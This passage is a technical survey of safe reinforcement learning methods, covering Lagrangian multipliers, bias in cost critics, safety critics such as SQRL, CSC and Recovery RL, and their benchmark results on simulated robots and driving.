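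TD3-Lagrangian applies the same construction to TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic actor. The actor cannot mix the two routes, so when they are nearly tied, it switches between them as the multiplier changes. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag apply the construction to offline algorithms.

On-policy methods can compare the measured cost of recent episodes with the limit. SAC-Lag as described here uses the cost critic, which estimates a discounted sum, so the limit needs converting. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use

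$$l=l_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

for episodes of $T$ steps. With 400 steps, $\gamma=0.975$ and an episode limit of 10, the critic's limit is about 1. The formula spreads the cost evenly over the episode, which is reasonable for a speeding robot but less so for a robot that occasionally hits something.

### Why the cost estimate comes out too low

Suppose four routes each have a true cost of 1.2, and the critic's estimate for each is wrong by $+0.3$ or $-0.3$ with equal probability, independently of the others. Each estimate is correct on average. An agent that picks the route with the lowest estimate will nevertheless find one at 0.9 unless all four errors are positive, which happens once in 16 times. The average of the lowest estimate is

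$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.9+\tfrac{1}{16}\times 1.5\approx 0.94.$$

The true cost exceeds the limit of 1, but the estimated cost is below it. With $\eta=0.1$, the multiplier falls by about 0.006 when it should rise by 0.02. This reduces the penalty on cost while the agent is already over the limit, so the next update makes the policy riskier.

With only two routes the average would be 1.05, so the bias grows with the number of options. A continuous action space has very many options, although neighbouring actions share much of their error. SAC-Lag's policy weighs cost against reward rather than simply picking the action with the lowest cost. A higher multiplier makes errors in cost influence the choice of action more, and at $\lambda=0$ this source of bias disappears.

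Backups then carry the error to earlier steps. If each backup added the same error $b$, the total would approach

$$b+\gamma b+\gamma^2 b+\dots=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per backup could grow to 1. An episode limit of 25 over 1,000 steps converts to 2.5 on the critic's scale, so the accumulated error would be 40% of the limit. Real errors vary from step to step, and new data partly corrects them, but the agent gets that data by taking the actions whose cost was underestimated and incurring their actual cost.

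SAC's paired reward critics guard against the opposite bias in reward, but plain SAC-Lag has no such protection for cost.

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lag on two tasks. During training, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted cost, and compared it with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policies satisfied the constraint poorly. They plot the results as curves but give no single number for the gap.

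*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also found consistent underestimation in two on-policy algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, using 1,000 episodes to measure each true value. The paper also derives the bias mathematically. For Q-learning, the bias arises because the minimum of noisy values tends to fall below the true minimum. For actor-critic methods, the derivation assumes that the critic does not, on average, overestimate costs for the policy that the true costs would have produced. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the derivation for algorithms like SAC-Lag.

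### Raising the estimate with several critics

Wu and colleagues replace the single cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, a value chosen to lie above the true cost most of the time. Like Guo and colleagues, they add a multiple of the spread between several cost critics to the mean:

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,Q_c^i(s,a)+k\cdot\text{std}_i\,Q_c^i(s,a).$$

The standard deviation measures how much the critics disagree, which usually happens where data is scarce. An action therefore gets a low cost estimate only if the critics agree that its cost is low.

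Requiring the cost bound to be within the limit makes the chosen policy safer but leaves the algorithm fewer policies to choose from. If the bound is at least as high as the true cost, every policy whose bound is within the limit is safe. But the algorithm also rejects some safe policies. With a limit of 1, for example, it rejects a policy with a true cost of 0.95 and a bound of 1.05. If the best safe policy is among those rejected, the agent earns less reward.

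Suppose four critics estimate the corridor's cost to the robot at 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1, and all four estimate the detour's cost at 0. The corridor estimates have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.22.

| Weight on disagreement ($k$) | Corridor's cost bound | Largest permitted share of corridor trips | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 56% | 8.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 52% | 8.57 |
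| 2 | 2.25 | 44% | 8.50 |

The loss is small here because the critics' estimates are nearly equal. It would be larger early in training, or in a task where the most rewarding behaviour is also the least explored.

The bound fails when the critics share the same error. They learn from the same data, so if costs are rare, they may all predict almost no cost. They then disagree little, and the bound is too low. Wu and colleagues found that early in training the bound overestimated cost in Hopper, where a simulated robot has a speed limit, but not in PointButton2, a navigation task with sparse costs.

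WCSAC, an earlier off-policy algorithm, instead adds caution by replacing expected cost with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. CVaR reflects how much cost varies between episodes, whereas disagreement between critics reflects uncertainty in the estimate of average cost. A limit on CVaR would therefore be stricter than the same limit on expected cost even if CVaR were estimated perfectly.

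### Making the multiplier respond faster

Training can be unstable even when the cost estimate is correct. For a fixed policy with cost $C$ and cost limit $l$, the multiplier's part of the objective is $\lambda(l-C)$, which is linear in $\lambda$. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the multiplier that exactly minimizes this term therefore jumps from zero to its largest allowed value as the cost crosses the limit, even if the estimate is perfect.

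SAC-Lag avoids the jump by taking small steps, but this makes the multiplier respond late. It builds up while the agent is over the limit and stays high after the cost has come down, so the agent becomes too cautious. The multiplier then drifts down, sometimes so far that the violations return.

Adding a penalty $\frac{\delta}{2}\lambda^2$ to the multiplier's objective smooths the jump. The minimum becomes $\lambda=\max(0,(C-l)/\delta)$, which changes continuously with $C$. However, this multiplier is zero whenever the agent is within the limit. The robot needs a multiplier of 0.5, so with $\delta=0.2$ its cost would have to stay at 1.1, above the limit of 1. The smoothing therefore causes a lasting violation in any task that needs a positive multiplier.

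Wu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian instead, a standard method from constrained optimization. It keeps the accumulated multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty. Writing $\bar Q_c$ for the average cost bound, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_r]-\lambda(\bar Q_c-l)-\frac{\rho}{2}(\bar Q_c-l)^2$$

when $\lambda/\rho>l-\bar Q_c$, and only the reward otherwise. Differentiating with respect to cost shows that the policy update uses an effective multiplier of

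$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\rho(\bar Q_c-l)\big).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, $\rho=10$ and $l=1$, a cost of 1.02 immediately raises the effective multiplier to 0.7, and a cost of 0.98 lowers it to 0.3. A cost of 0.9 lowers it to zero, although the stored multiplier $\lambda$ is still 0.5. When the cost is exactly 1, the effective and stored multipliers are equal, so there is none of the lasting violation that plain quadratic smoothing causes.

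PID Lagrangian methods, which come from control engineering, set the multiplier from three terms: the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess, and the rate at which cost is rising. Ordinary SAC-Lag uses only the accumulated excess, and the augmented Lagrangian in effect adds the current excess.

Wu and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\rho$, the policy and multiplier change at a steadily decreasing rate near a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes continuous time and smooth functions, so it doesn't guarantee stability for neural networks that learn from random batches. But it suggests why the two remedies work well together. A steadier policy collects more data about similar behaviour, so the critics' estimates move closer together and the confidence bound falls towards the true cost. This expands the set of permitted policies again, and the agent recovers some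 of the lost reward. In the experiments, the differences between the critics' estimates shrank during training, and the bound approached the measured cost.

### How the combined method performed

Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL) adds both remedies to SAC. Wu and colleagues tested it on Safety Gym navigation tasks and on simulated robots with speed limits, with six training runs per task. The off-policy baselines were WCSAC, SAC with a PID multiplier, and CVPO, which separates the constrained optimization from fitting the policy. CAL outperformed all three when data was limited. It also reached rewards comparable to those of the best on-policy baseline in each task, using far fewer samples than the 5 million those baselines received. None of the on-policy baselines met the constraint on every task. One of them, IPO, earned higher rewards than CAL on several navigation tasks.

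With $k=0$, violations increased, and CAL never learned a policy within the limit on PointButton2 or CarButton1. With $\rho=0$, both reward and cost oscillated severely. Setting either too high slowed learning or reduced the reward.

CAL also updated its networks 20 times per environment step on most tasks, more than the baselines did by default. This could have explained its advantage, so Wu and colleagues gave the baselines more updates on two tasks. The baselines then earned more reward but did not satisfy the constraint any better, as one would expect if extra training on biased targets does not remove the bias.

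CAL was less successful at meeting its constraint in a test on a real advertising platform, though it still beat the baselines. The algorithms set bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks, with one policy update a week, and had to meet each advertiser's target for return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 226 units of payments, against 96 for the best baseline, and missed the target in 17.3% of cases, against 19.5% for that baseline.

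### Remembering unsafe states

Gao and colleagues correct underestimation where they expect it to matter most. Their method, MICE, stores states where the agent incurred a cost and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in this memory. The closer the match, the larger the extra cost $c^I$ that the algorithm adds to the backup:

$$c+\beta c^I+\gamma Q_c(s',a').$$

The factor $\beta$ rises when the critic underestimates the cost measured in recent episodes and falls when the critic overestimates it. This raises estimates mainly near known hazards, unlike a general upper bound.

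MICE is an on-policy method. Gao and colleagues combined it with CPO and with a PID multiplier, and trained it for 10 million steps on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited robots, with six runs each and a cost limit of 25. The baselines were PID Lagrangian, CUP, which corrects each policy update to respect the constraint, and Saute and Simmer, which add the remaining cost budget to the state. In the learning curves, MICE had fewer violations than the baselines and similar or higher reward. On the speed-limited robots, it had no violations throughout training.

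Two of the comparisons are also relevant to SAC-Lag. Taking the larger of two cost critics' estimates, whereas SAC takes the smaller of two reward estimates, reduced the bias in two navigation tasks but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks, which also limits CAL's confidence bound. They call the two-critic variant TD3PID, but it is PID Lagrangian with paired cost critics, not TD3-Lagrangian. Replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced performance, and a constant of 5 caused more violations than 3, so making every estimate more pessimistic does not reliably make an agent safer.

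The convergence theorem for MICE gives no reason to expect the method's extra cost to provide protection late in training. The formula for $\beta$ includes a factor of $\gamma^n$ after $n$ updates, so the extra cost shrinks toward zero, which is why the estimate converges. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is below 0.0001 after 1,000 updates.

### Exploring without exceeding the limit

An off-policy agent may explore with a less safe policy than the one it is training. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced ORAC, which explores actions that might have a high reward and a low cost given the critics' uncertainty. ORAC is designed to produce a safe final policy but does not guarantee safe exploration. Constrained Optimistic Exploration Q-learning (COX-Q), by Li and colleagues, is designed to keep the cost of exploration within the limit as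 well.

Before the agent acts, COX-Q shifts the policy's average action. If the predicted cost is below the limit, it shifts the action in the direction that most increases an optimistic estimate of reward. If the predicted cost is above the limit, it adjusts that direction so that a small step should neither raise cost nor lower reward. It then shortens the step to keep the predicted cost within the limit, and reduces the maximum step length if the cost in recent data has been too high. This control relies on the cost critic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when the critic is unreliable, especially early in training.

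To improve the estimates, COX-Q uses quantile critics, which predict a range of possible totals instead of one average. It pools the predictions of five critics, then discards some of the highest for reward and some of the lowest for cost to counteract the expected bias in each. Discarding predictions slowed learning in navigation tasks, so Li and colleagues turned it off there and used a CVaR-based upper bound on cost.

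They ran three sets of experiments:

- Four robots with speed limits, with 10 runs each. The main text gives a limit of 5 per episode, but the appendix gives 25.
- Five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, also with 10 runs each.
- Three driving scenarios in the SMARTS simulator with a limit of 0.01, and one run per algorithm.

The off-policy baselines in the first two sets were CAL, ORAC, a version of WCSAC with quantile critics, and SAC-Lag with a conservative pair of cost critics. The on-policy baselines included CUP and PID Lagrangian methods. COX-Q learned faster than the on-policy methods and kept its training cost near or below the limit on the speed-limited robots. The humanoid task did not test the baselines' safety, because none of them learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed limit. In navigation, COX-Q's reward matched or exceeded the baselines' and was clearly higher on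 CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1.

The driving results are the most detailed. Each cell in this table gives the counts for overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction, in that order.

| Algorithm | Collisions in 2,000 test episodes | Timeouts in the same tests | Unsafe events during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID multiplier (on-policy) | 331 / 183 / 195 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3,697 / 4,969 / 5,513 |
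| SAC-Lag | 194 / 33 / 55 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 1,570 / 1,755 / 1,965 |
| CAL | 186 / 23 / 36 | 1 / 1 / 17 | 1,544 / 739 / 1,675 |
| ORAC with quantile critics | 97 / 18 / 28 | 887 / 12 / 86 | 3,215 / 3,589 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 12 / 21 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 1,665 / 1,123 / 1,794 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many collisions as SAC-Lag in every scenario. ORAC with the same kind of critics came close, which suggests that better cost estimates account for much of the gain. The exploration method seems to matter more for timeouts and unsafe events in training. ORAC's policy was clearly over-conservative in overtaking, where it timed out in 44% of tests, and ORAC had roughly two to three times as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q. But CAL, which has no special exploration method, had the fewest unsafe training events in all three scenarios.

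None of the algorithms met the limit. A collision costs 10, so a limit of 0.01 allows one collision per 1,000 episodes. COX-Q's 12 collisions at the intersection alone give an average cost of 0.06 per episode, six times the limit. Li and colleagues chose the strict limit to keep the car in the unsafe region during training and test how COX-Q handles conflicts between reward and cost. The experiment therefore compares how well the algorithms reduce crashes, but gives little evidence of whether they can hold cost at a chosen level. Each algorithm was also trained only once, so the experiment cannot show how much the results vary between runs.

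In these experiments, Li and colleagues updated CAL's networks once per environment step instead of the original 20 times, because the higher rate made policies over-conservative when each step's cost was either 0 or 1. The original robot experiments used speed as the cost, which gives the critic a signal at every step. The adjustment was reasonable, but a method that beats this version of CAL doesn't necessarily beat CAL as its designers tuned it. Li and colleagues also wrote their own version of ORAC because its code was not available.

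In the navigation tasks, reward and cost pulled exploration in conflicting directions in fewer than 10% of early steps (fewer than 2% in PointPush1), so COX-Q explored much like ORAC. The cost critics underestimated cost early in training, and violations followed during both training and testing. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, more than exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are sparse. They suggest replaying informative experiences more often to give the critic more training on the rare costs.

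### Sensitivity to the multiplier's settings

The right multiplier depends on the units of reward and cost. If the robot's rewards were ten times larger, the multiplier that balances its two routes would rise from 0.5 to 5. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a constant cost of 1.8, the multiplier would need about 2,100 updates to reach 0.5 but about 21,000 to reach 5. The agent would exceed the limit for most of that time. An algorithm that looks unsafe in a short experiment may therefore have started with too low a multiplier.

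*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a range of fixed multipliers and found that the useful range varies across environments. The largest tested multiplier up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty was 1 in DarkRoom (a simple navigation task), 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. These were not SAC-Lag agents, but the units problem is the same for any method that subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost.

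Automatic adjustment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *CSPO* (2026) varied the initial multiplier and its learning rate for PPO-Lagrangian. High initial values often led to over-conservative policies, and low ones to long periods of violation or oscillating cost. The learning rate also affected how strongly cost oscillated. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) argues that both ordinary and PID multipliers need retuning for each environment. Both papers propose a competing method and use PPO in their comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about SAC-Lag. In an off-policy method, the wrong settings and a biased cost critic could also worsen each other's effects.

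A multiplier can be too large as well as too slow. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, developed an early off-policy Lagrangian method that minimizes costs such as motor effort while requiring a minimum reward. Since an untrained agent cannot yet earn that reward, the multiplier grows quickly at first, and the large combined values can destabilize the actor. Their remedy is to divide the objective by $1+\lambda$. Applied to a cost limit, this gives

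$$\frac{Q_r-\lambda(Q_c-l)}{1+\lambda},$$

which preserves the ranking of actions but keeps the weights on reward and cost between 0 and 1.

Bohez and colleagues also train a network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so the constraint can apply at every state instead of on average. This adds more to tune. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a common problem even with a single multiplier, and extends the augmented Lagrangian to stabilize per-state multipliers.

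The newer algorithms have their own settings to tune. Wu and colleagues set CAL's penalty weight $\rho$ to 10 for most tasks, 100 for Ant, and 1,000 for HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Li and colleagues started the multiplier at 1 for speed-limit and driving tasks but at 0.001 for navigation. A SAC-Lag baseline that keeps one default setting across all these tasks is tuned less than the method it is compared with.

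## Safety critics that block or replace actions

Algorithms with a safety critic estimate the risk that an action will lead to a failure, such as a fall or a collision, before the agent executes it. If the estimated risk is too high, the agent takes a different action. A Lagrange multiplier changes the policy's preferences gradually, so the agent can still take dangerous actions in the meantime. Checking each action is most useful during training, when the policy is still poor and a failure could damage a real robot.

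### How far ahead the critic looks

Because a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the safety critic's backup differs slightly from that of an ordinary cost critic. Writing $c$ for the cost of being in state $s$, it is

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c+(1-c)\,\gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

The factor $1-c$ removes the future term after a failure, so the estimate never exceeds 1. The safety critic has its own discount factor $\gamma_c$, so a failure that is certain to occur in $k$ steps has a value of $\gamma_c^k$.

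Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a staircase and its policy keeps driving it forward. With $\gamma_c=0.7$, the estimated risk of rolling on is 0.7 one step from the edge, 0.49 two steps away, 0.118 six steps away and 0.082 seven steps away. If the agent may only take actions with an estimated risk of at most $\varepsilon=0.1$, the critic allows the robot to roll on at seven steps and blocks it at six. This is early enough for a robot that can brake within three steps, but a heavier one that needs eight falls down the stairs even though the critic's estimates are correct. In general, the critic blocks an action that makes failure inevitable only if the failure is fewer than $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma_c$ steps away.

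The discount also combines the probability of a fall and its delay into one number. A 17% chance of falling on the next step has a value of $0.7\times0.17\approx0.119$, almost the same as a certain fall six steps away. Small recurring risks can stay below the threshold indefinitely, so a threshold of 0.1 doesn't limit failures to one episode in ten. If the robot has a 4% chance of falling at every step, its estimated risk is only 0.085, yet it would fall in 71% of 30-step episodes.

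A higher $\gamma_c$ gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that it can also make the critic assign high risk to so many states that it no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

### Sampling only actions below a threshold

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), which trains the critic somewhere failures are tolerable before the agent starts on the real task. The values 0.7 and 0.1 in the staircase example are SQRL's defaults.

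During pretraining, the agent learns an easier task with SAC and fails often enough to give the critic examples of failure. The critic trains on a small store of recent episodes in which the agent already kept within the risk threshold. Older episodes would make it overestimate risk, because a cautious action can lead to failure when a reckless policy chooses the actions that follow. The agent also deliberately samples actions just under the threshold, where more data helps the critic most.

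On the real task, the agent draws several actions from its policy, discards those with a risk above $\varepsilon$, and samples from the rest, favouring those more likely under the policy. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. SQRL also adds the estimated risk to the policy's objective with a Lagrange multiplier, so that the policy learns to propose fewer actions that the critic will reject.

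Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during this phase keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes an exact critic, pretraining data that covers everything the agent will encounter, and a safe action in every safe state. It also assumes that any action that can cause an immediate failure does so with probability above $\varepsilon$, which excludes the robot with a 4% risk per step. The experiments don't rely on these assumptions.

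The experiments covered three simulated tasks:

- A point agent must reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round.
- A four-legged robot, Minitaur, learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then has to reach 0.4 without falling. In a variant, the friction under its feet rises by 25% instead.
- A five-fingered hand learns to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then by one and a half times as much, without dropping it.

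The baselines included SAC without a safety critic, CPO, an ensemble version of SAC, and two methods that penalize risk, all with the same pretraining and fine-tuning. In the lava task, every method learned to perform well, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%. Minitaur fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with plain SAC. In the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC performed better. The paper gives the rewards only in plots. The failure rates leave out pretraining, which by default lasted 500,000 steps, as long as the fine-tuning. SQRL therefore suits a designer who has a simulator or a padded test area, but these results don't show that it reduces the total number of failures.

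The cube result is a mild case of stalling. Srinivasan and colleagues describe that policy as overly cautious. When no sampled action passes the test, the agent usually falls back on an action that steadies the robot, which limits the reward it can collect for the rest of the episode. A tight threshold makes this more common. In the lava task, an agent with $\varepsilon=0.05$ took the long way round, while one with $\varepsilon=0.2$ crossed the bridge. Without the longer route, the stricter agent might never have reached the goal.

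An untrained critic causes the same problem. Early in pretraining, it predicted failure for most actions and rejected many safe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore sample the next action in the backup from the unfiltered policy, although their theory calls for the filtered one. They also found that continuing to train the critic during fine-tuning raised the reward considerably, because this corrected its excessive pessimism.

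### Overestimating risk on purpose

The algorithm in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, abbreviated CSC, needs no separate practice environment. It learns from the agent's own failures on the task and makes up for the critic's inexperience by pushing its estimates upwards. The critic minimizes

$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

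where $y$ is the ordinary backup target and $w$ sets the strength of the push. The first part raises the risk of actions that the current policy favours and lowers the risk of actions common in the stored data. It is Conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed.

If the critic were a simple table with a fixed target, the minimum would be

$$Q_c(s,a)=y+w\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

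where $b(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the stored data in that state. Let $w=0.1$. If the policy picks an action 60% of the time and the action makes up 20% of the data, its estimated risk rises by 0.2. If the policy picks an action 10% of the time and it makes up 40% of the data, its estimated risk *falls* by 0.075. The average over the policy's own choices never falls, but a single action can end up with an estimate that is too low.

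The formula also suggests how CSC could stall. If the policy has just begun to favour an action, choosing it 20% of the time, but the action makes up only 2% of the data, the formula raises its estimated risk by 0.9, however safe it is. The agent then avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

CSC tightens its threshold when the agent has recently failed more often:

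$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(l-\hat f),$$

where $l$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat f$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate reaches 3%, the threshold is zero and no action with a positive estimated risk can pass. In practice, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the least risky of those that pass, or the least risky of all if none passes. If the code follows this description, the threshold makes no difference to the choice, because the agent takes the least risky of the 100 samples either way. The limit would then affect behaviour only through the Lagrange multiplier that CSC also uses when it updates the policy.

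The paper proves an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. One term in the bound is $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest change in average risk at any state, where $\delta$ limits how far an update may move the policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the factor is 1,400, so even a change in risk of 0.001 makes this term 1.4. A bound above 1 on a probability is uninformative, but the deliberate overestimate enters with the opposite sign and can bring the bound back down. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing $w$ well.

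The experiments used five simulated tasks with four training runs each. A point agent and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or pushing it out of bounds, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The baselines were CPO, Q-ensembles, which estimates risk from the disagreement between several critics, and an unconstrained algorithm, run both with and without a penalty of 10 for each failure. CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and Q-ensembles also reached almost zero failures, but later in training.

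Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower growth in reward. Even with a limit of zero, the agent failed many times at first, because a critic trained on few failures cannot predict which actions lead to them. The failure rate dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes. The paper also warns that CSC will fail on tasks that are hard to perform at all, for example because the agent is unstable. For the walking robot, CSC and every baseline started from a controller that could already stand.

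### Handing control to a recovery policy

Both SQRL and CSC choose among actions that the task policy proposes, so neither helps much if all of those are dangerous. Recovery RL trains a separate recovery policy only to reduce the estimated risk. The task policy is trained with SAC to maximize reward alone. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and if that action's estimated risk is above $\varepsilon$, the recovery policy acts instead.

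Thananjeyan and colleagues built model-free and model-based recovery policies. The model-free policy is a network that outputs an action with low estimated risk. The model-based policy uses a dynamics model, a learned predictor of the next state, to simulate several action sequences and choose the one with the lowest total risk. The critic uses the larger of two networks' estimates to avoid underestimating risk.

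Recovery RL pretrains its critic and recovery policy on recorded data that contains violations. For the navigation tasks, a script generated this data by repeatedly steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For Object Extraction, in which a robot arm must pull out a red block without toppling its neighbours, 363 of the 20,000 transitions contained a violation. Pretraining was critical to good performance on this task. Recovery RL still did well with only 1,000 transitions, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate, but did much worse with fewer.

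When the recovery policy takes over, the algorithm stores the *proposed* action for training the task policy, together with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced. Suppose the task policy proposes rolling on towards the stairs and the recovery policy brakes. The task policy is then trained as if rolling on had left the robot standing still with no reward, so it learns to try something else. If the algorithm stored braking instead, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it. Without this relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed Object Extraction. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the executed action, since they have to learn what each action does.

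The task policy may still learn slowly with relabelling. A proposed action that leaves the robot where it was resembles the rejected commands that Seurin and colleagues studied, and ordinary Q-learning values those commands only slightly below the best available action.

The experiments had six simulated tasks with 10 runs each, and an obstacle-avoidance task on a real surgical robot with three runs. Every violation ended the episode. The baselines were plain SAC, SQRL, a Lagrangian method, a method with a multiplier that declines over time, a fixed penalty on the reward, and RCPO, which subtracts the critic's risk estimate from the reward. The main measure was

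$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1},$$

counted over the whole of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and three times as high on the real robot. The baselines often completed the task about as many times but with many more violations. On the two block-extraction tasks, only the model-based recovery policy was clearly better than the baselines.

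This ratio heavily favors agents with almost no violations. An agent with 20 successes and no violations scores 21, while one with 200 successes and 9 violations scores 20.1. The separate counts of successes and violations show that most of Recovery RL's lead didn't come from giving up successes to avoid violations, because it succeeded about as often as the best baseline, or more often, on every simulated task except block extraction with a moving obstacle.

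The comparison with SQRL is less convincing because it tested SQRL's filter without SQRL's own training procedure. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the critic's discount factor and risk threshold for Recovery RL, then used the same values for every baseline with a safety critic. They also took SQRL's initial multiplier from the Lagrangian baseline and trained its critic on the scripted violations instead of on practice in an easier task.

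In several tasks, most violations happened after the recovery policy had taken control (83–86% in Maze, a navigation task, and 95–98% in Object Extraction). Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, since a system that predicts violations could call a human supervisor. But they note that these figures count late warnings as recovery failures. In Maze, the discount factor $\gamma_c$ was 0.5 and the risk threshold $\varepsilon$ was 0.15, so even an exact critic would react to a certain collision only two steps ahead, leaving a supervisor very little time. On the real robot, every violation happened while the task policy was still in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

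Recovery RL can also stall when its two policies conflict. The recovery policy ignores reward and minimizes risk, even when a small correction would be enough. If the goal lies beyond a risky area, the task policy may keep moving the agent forward while the recovery policy keeps moving it back. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes agents getting stuck in this way near the boundaries of safe regions.

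### Recovery RL in a shared framework

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced a toolkit that runs several off-policy safe algorithms on the same TD3-based code. It includes Recovery RL but neither SQRL nor CSC, and its version of Recovery RL differs considerably from the original. It has no pretraining, and the critic blocks nothing during the first 20% of training. Episodes continue after a violation, because ending them kept the agents from learning to drive. The critic's discount factor is 0.99 and its threshold 0.1 on every task, so it reacts to an inevitable failure up to 229 steps away. Thananjeyan and colleagues had used discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85 and tuned both settings for each task.

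In the 2022 tests, this version did poorly. On a task with a speed limit, Recovery RL exceeded the limit about 187 times per episode, compared with 7 for an off-policy Lagrangian method. In a driving simulator, Recovery RL reached its destination more often than the Lagrangian method (78% against 74%) but had a higher cost per episode (14 against 9).

The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues covers six tasks with five runs each. The table gives the return, then the share of test-episode steps that broke the constraint, where the goal was zero. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) is a Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier for each state. Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which they proposed in the same study, trains the policy with a fixed penalty on excess risk, then adjusts each action in up to 20 small steps until the estimated cost is acceptable.

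| Task | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | USL | TD3 (no constraint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 966 / 15.1% | 897 / 27.2% | 979 / 1.1% | 966 / 0.6% | 1,382 / 95.3% |
| Balancing a pole | 204 / 0.1% | 232 / 0.0% | 214 / 0.0% | 228 / 0.0% | 238 / 12.9% |
| Drone following a path | 229 / 6.2% | 241 / 5.8% | 218 / 6.3% | 242 / 0.2% | 249 / 48.4% |
| Safety Gym navigation | 12.2 / 4.1% | 12.3 / 2.5% | 9.7 / 1.8% | 6.4 / 1.5% | 13.7 / 5.4% |
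| Arm pushing a cube | 0.89 / 0.7% | 0.77 / 6.3% | 0.92 / 3.5% | 0.96 / 0.2% | 0.16 / 12.6% |
| Driving | 0.78 / 2.8% | 0.74 / 1.9% | 0.69 / 0.7% | 0.73 / 0.9% | 0.80 / 3.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Recovery RL is comparatively ineffective at reducing cost, and they attribute this to errors in its safety critic. Its final policies, however, had fewer violations than the Lagrangian method's on the ant and cube tasks, about as many in balancing and path-following, and more in navigation and driving. The Lagrangian figure for the cube task needs checking, because it is identical to another method's, including the margin of error. The case against Recovery RL is stronger during training, when it had more violations than the Lagrangian method on five of the six tasks and more than FAC on all six. But Recovery RL was run without the pretraining that is meant to protect the agent during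 this phase.

The driving results in the two papers seem to come from the same runs, so they don't count as a second confirmation. The success rates are almost identical, and the 2023 violation rates equal the 2022 costs divided by 500 steps.

USL had the fewest violations on most tasks, though in navigation it earned about half as much reward as Recovery RL. The USL paper also tested the method's two parts separately on the ant task. Correcting the actions of a policy trained only for reward left violations in 39% of steps. Training with the penalty but without corrections left 5%, and combining the two left 0.6%. The task policy in Recovery RL also pursues reward alone, and learns to avoid danger only indirectly, from the poor results of its blocked proposals. That may partly explain why Recovery RL struggled in the SafeRL-Kit comparison. SQRL and CSC both include the estimated risk in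 the policy's objective, so their filters should have less to correct, but the comparison included neither method.

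## Constraints Penalized Q-learning step by step

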